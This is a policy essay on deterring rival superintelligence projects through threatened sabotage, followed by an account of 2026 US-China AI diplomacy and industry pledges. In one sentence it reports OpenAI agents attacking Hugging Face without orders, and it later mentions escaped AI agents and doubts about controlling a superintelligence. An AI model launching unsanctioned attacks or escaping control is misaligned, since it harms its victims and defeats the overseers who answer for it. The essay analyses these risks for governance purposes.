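States that can't trust a treaty might rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

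Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to stop a rival's race to superintelligence before it succeeds. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states could first spy on the project, then spoil its training with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A government that expects this response will not try to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They would combine this deterrence with controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and with efforts by each state to strengthen its own economy and army.

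The proposal is clever because it targets the shift in power that makes a declining state attack. Destroying a data centre is also much less terrible than a war between great powers. If it worked, the proposal would prevent one state from imposing permanent tyranny on the world without requiring anyone to give up their independence. But the method is itself a preventive attack, and it needs better intelligence than states usually have.

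Nobody knows how advanced an AI project must be before a rival state would sabotage it. AI improves a little every month, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion to mark the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear test of success. American and Chinese companies openly pursue superintelligence, and as far as the public knows, no government has sabotaged them. Either they have not reached the threshold or there is no deterrence yet, and the theory should give us a way to tell which.

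Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see a rival's progress clearly enough to act in time. False alarms are just as worrying. Suppose 5 per cent of large projects are real bids for dominance, and spies detect 90 per cent of those but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would then be false.

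Threats also encourage states to hide their programmes. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has shown that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and scientists into a secret weapons programme. A government that expected attacks on its data centres might bury them or spread them out, which would make deterrence and inspection harder. Sabotaging computers may also delay training only briefly, because an owner with backup copies can resume it elsewhere.

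The gravest objection is that a policy of attacking AI projects could itself start a war, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues want attacks to escalate in steps, starting with cyberattacks, but the victim decides how to respond, and a nuclear state could see missiles aimed at its data centres as the start of a larger attack.

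The risk of a mistaken strike rises with the number of rival states. If each rival had a 5 per cent chance per year of mistakenly striking a harmless project, a country with four rivals would face a 19 per cent risk a year, and a country with nine would face 37 per cent. The victim might also blame the wrong attacker. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without orders in July 2026 had hit a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have mistaken the attack for American sabotage.

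Deterrence by sabotage may well describe what frightened governments would do anyway, which makes it a useful warning to developers. The transparency it calls for is also valuable in its own right. But to keep a lasting peace, it would need the same monitoring as a treaty, and the consequences of a monitoring failure would be much worse than under a treaty.

### Where diplomacy stands

A hotline could help with false alarms, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but had not agreed on anything like this. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue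 amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

The next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific countries. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Press reports mention no separate session of the Dialogue, so the deadline was met only if the leaders' conversation counts. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Bessent as saying shortly before the summit that the governments were still establishing the channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

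Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. By contrast, when Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2024, both governments put in writing that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

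Even a written version would need to define terms such as "involved", since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but hardly in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Developing such scenarios would be a good task for the Dialogue, since neither side would have to reveal its models.

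Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start. Yet VOA reports that he has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These positions are compatible if he wants a deal between only two powers, but every other country would then have to live with rules it had no part in making.

American companies have also made promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic would let outside evaluators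 work inside the company, and Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, according to the ANI report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Neither company committed to a particular pace. Wang warned in an essay on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power to enforce an agreement. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can help governments agree on facts, but neither can inspect a data centre or punish anyone.

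| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on chips and remote access | Published limits, licences, penalties | Smuggling and false customer details |
| US-China incident channel | Whether it opens | Whether each side reports its worst incidents |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Almost nothing | Whether people really decide |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing until there is a text | Everything |
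| White House accord | Whether companies appoint auditors and committees | Whether the controls work, unless auditors publish |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether they start work and what they publish | Anything the companies keep from them |
| UN panel and dialogue | Reports and meetings | Not applicable, as they limit nobody's AI |

The American chip rule has the clearest limits and penalties, but the United States imposed it unilaterally. Nothing the two governments have agreed on so far includes numerical limits, inspections or penalties. The easiest place to start is the channel for reporting incidents, because each side gains from warning the other about an escaped AI agent, even if they trust each other on nothing else. They could agree on a short list of events that must be reported within hours, such as an AI system breaking into a foreign power grid, and then test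 the channel with regular drills.
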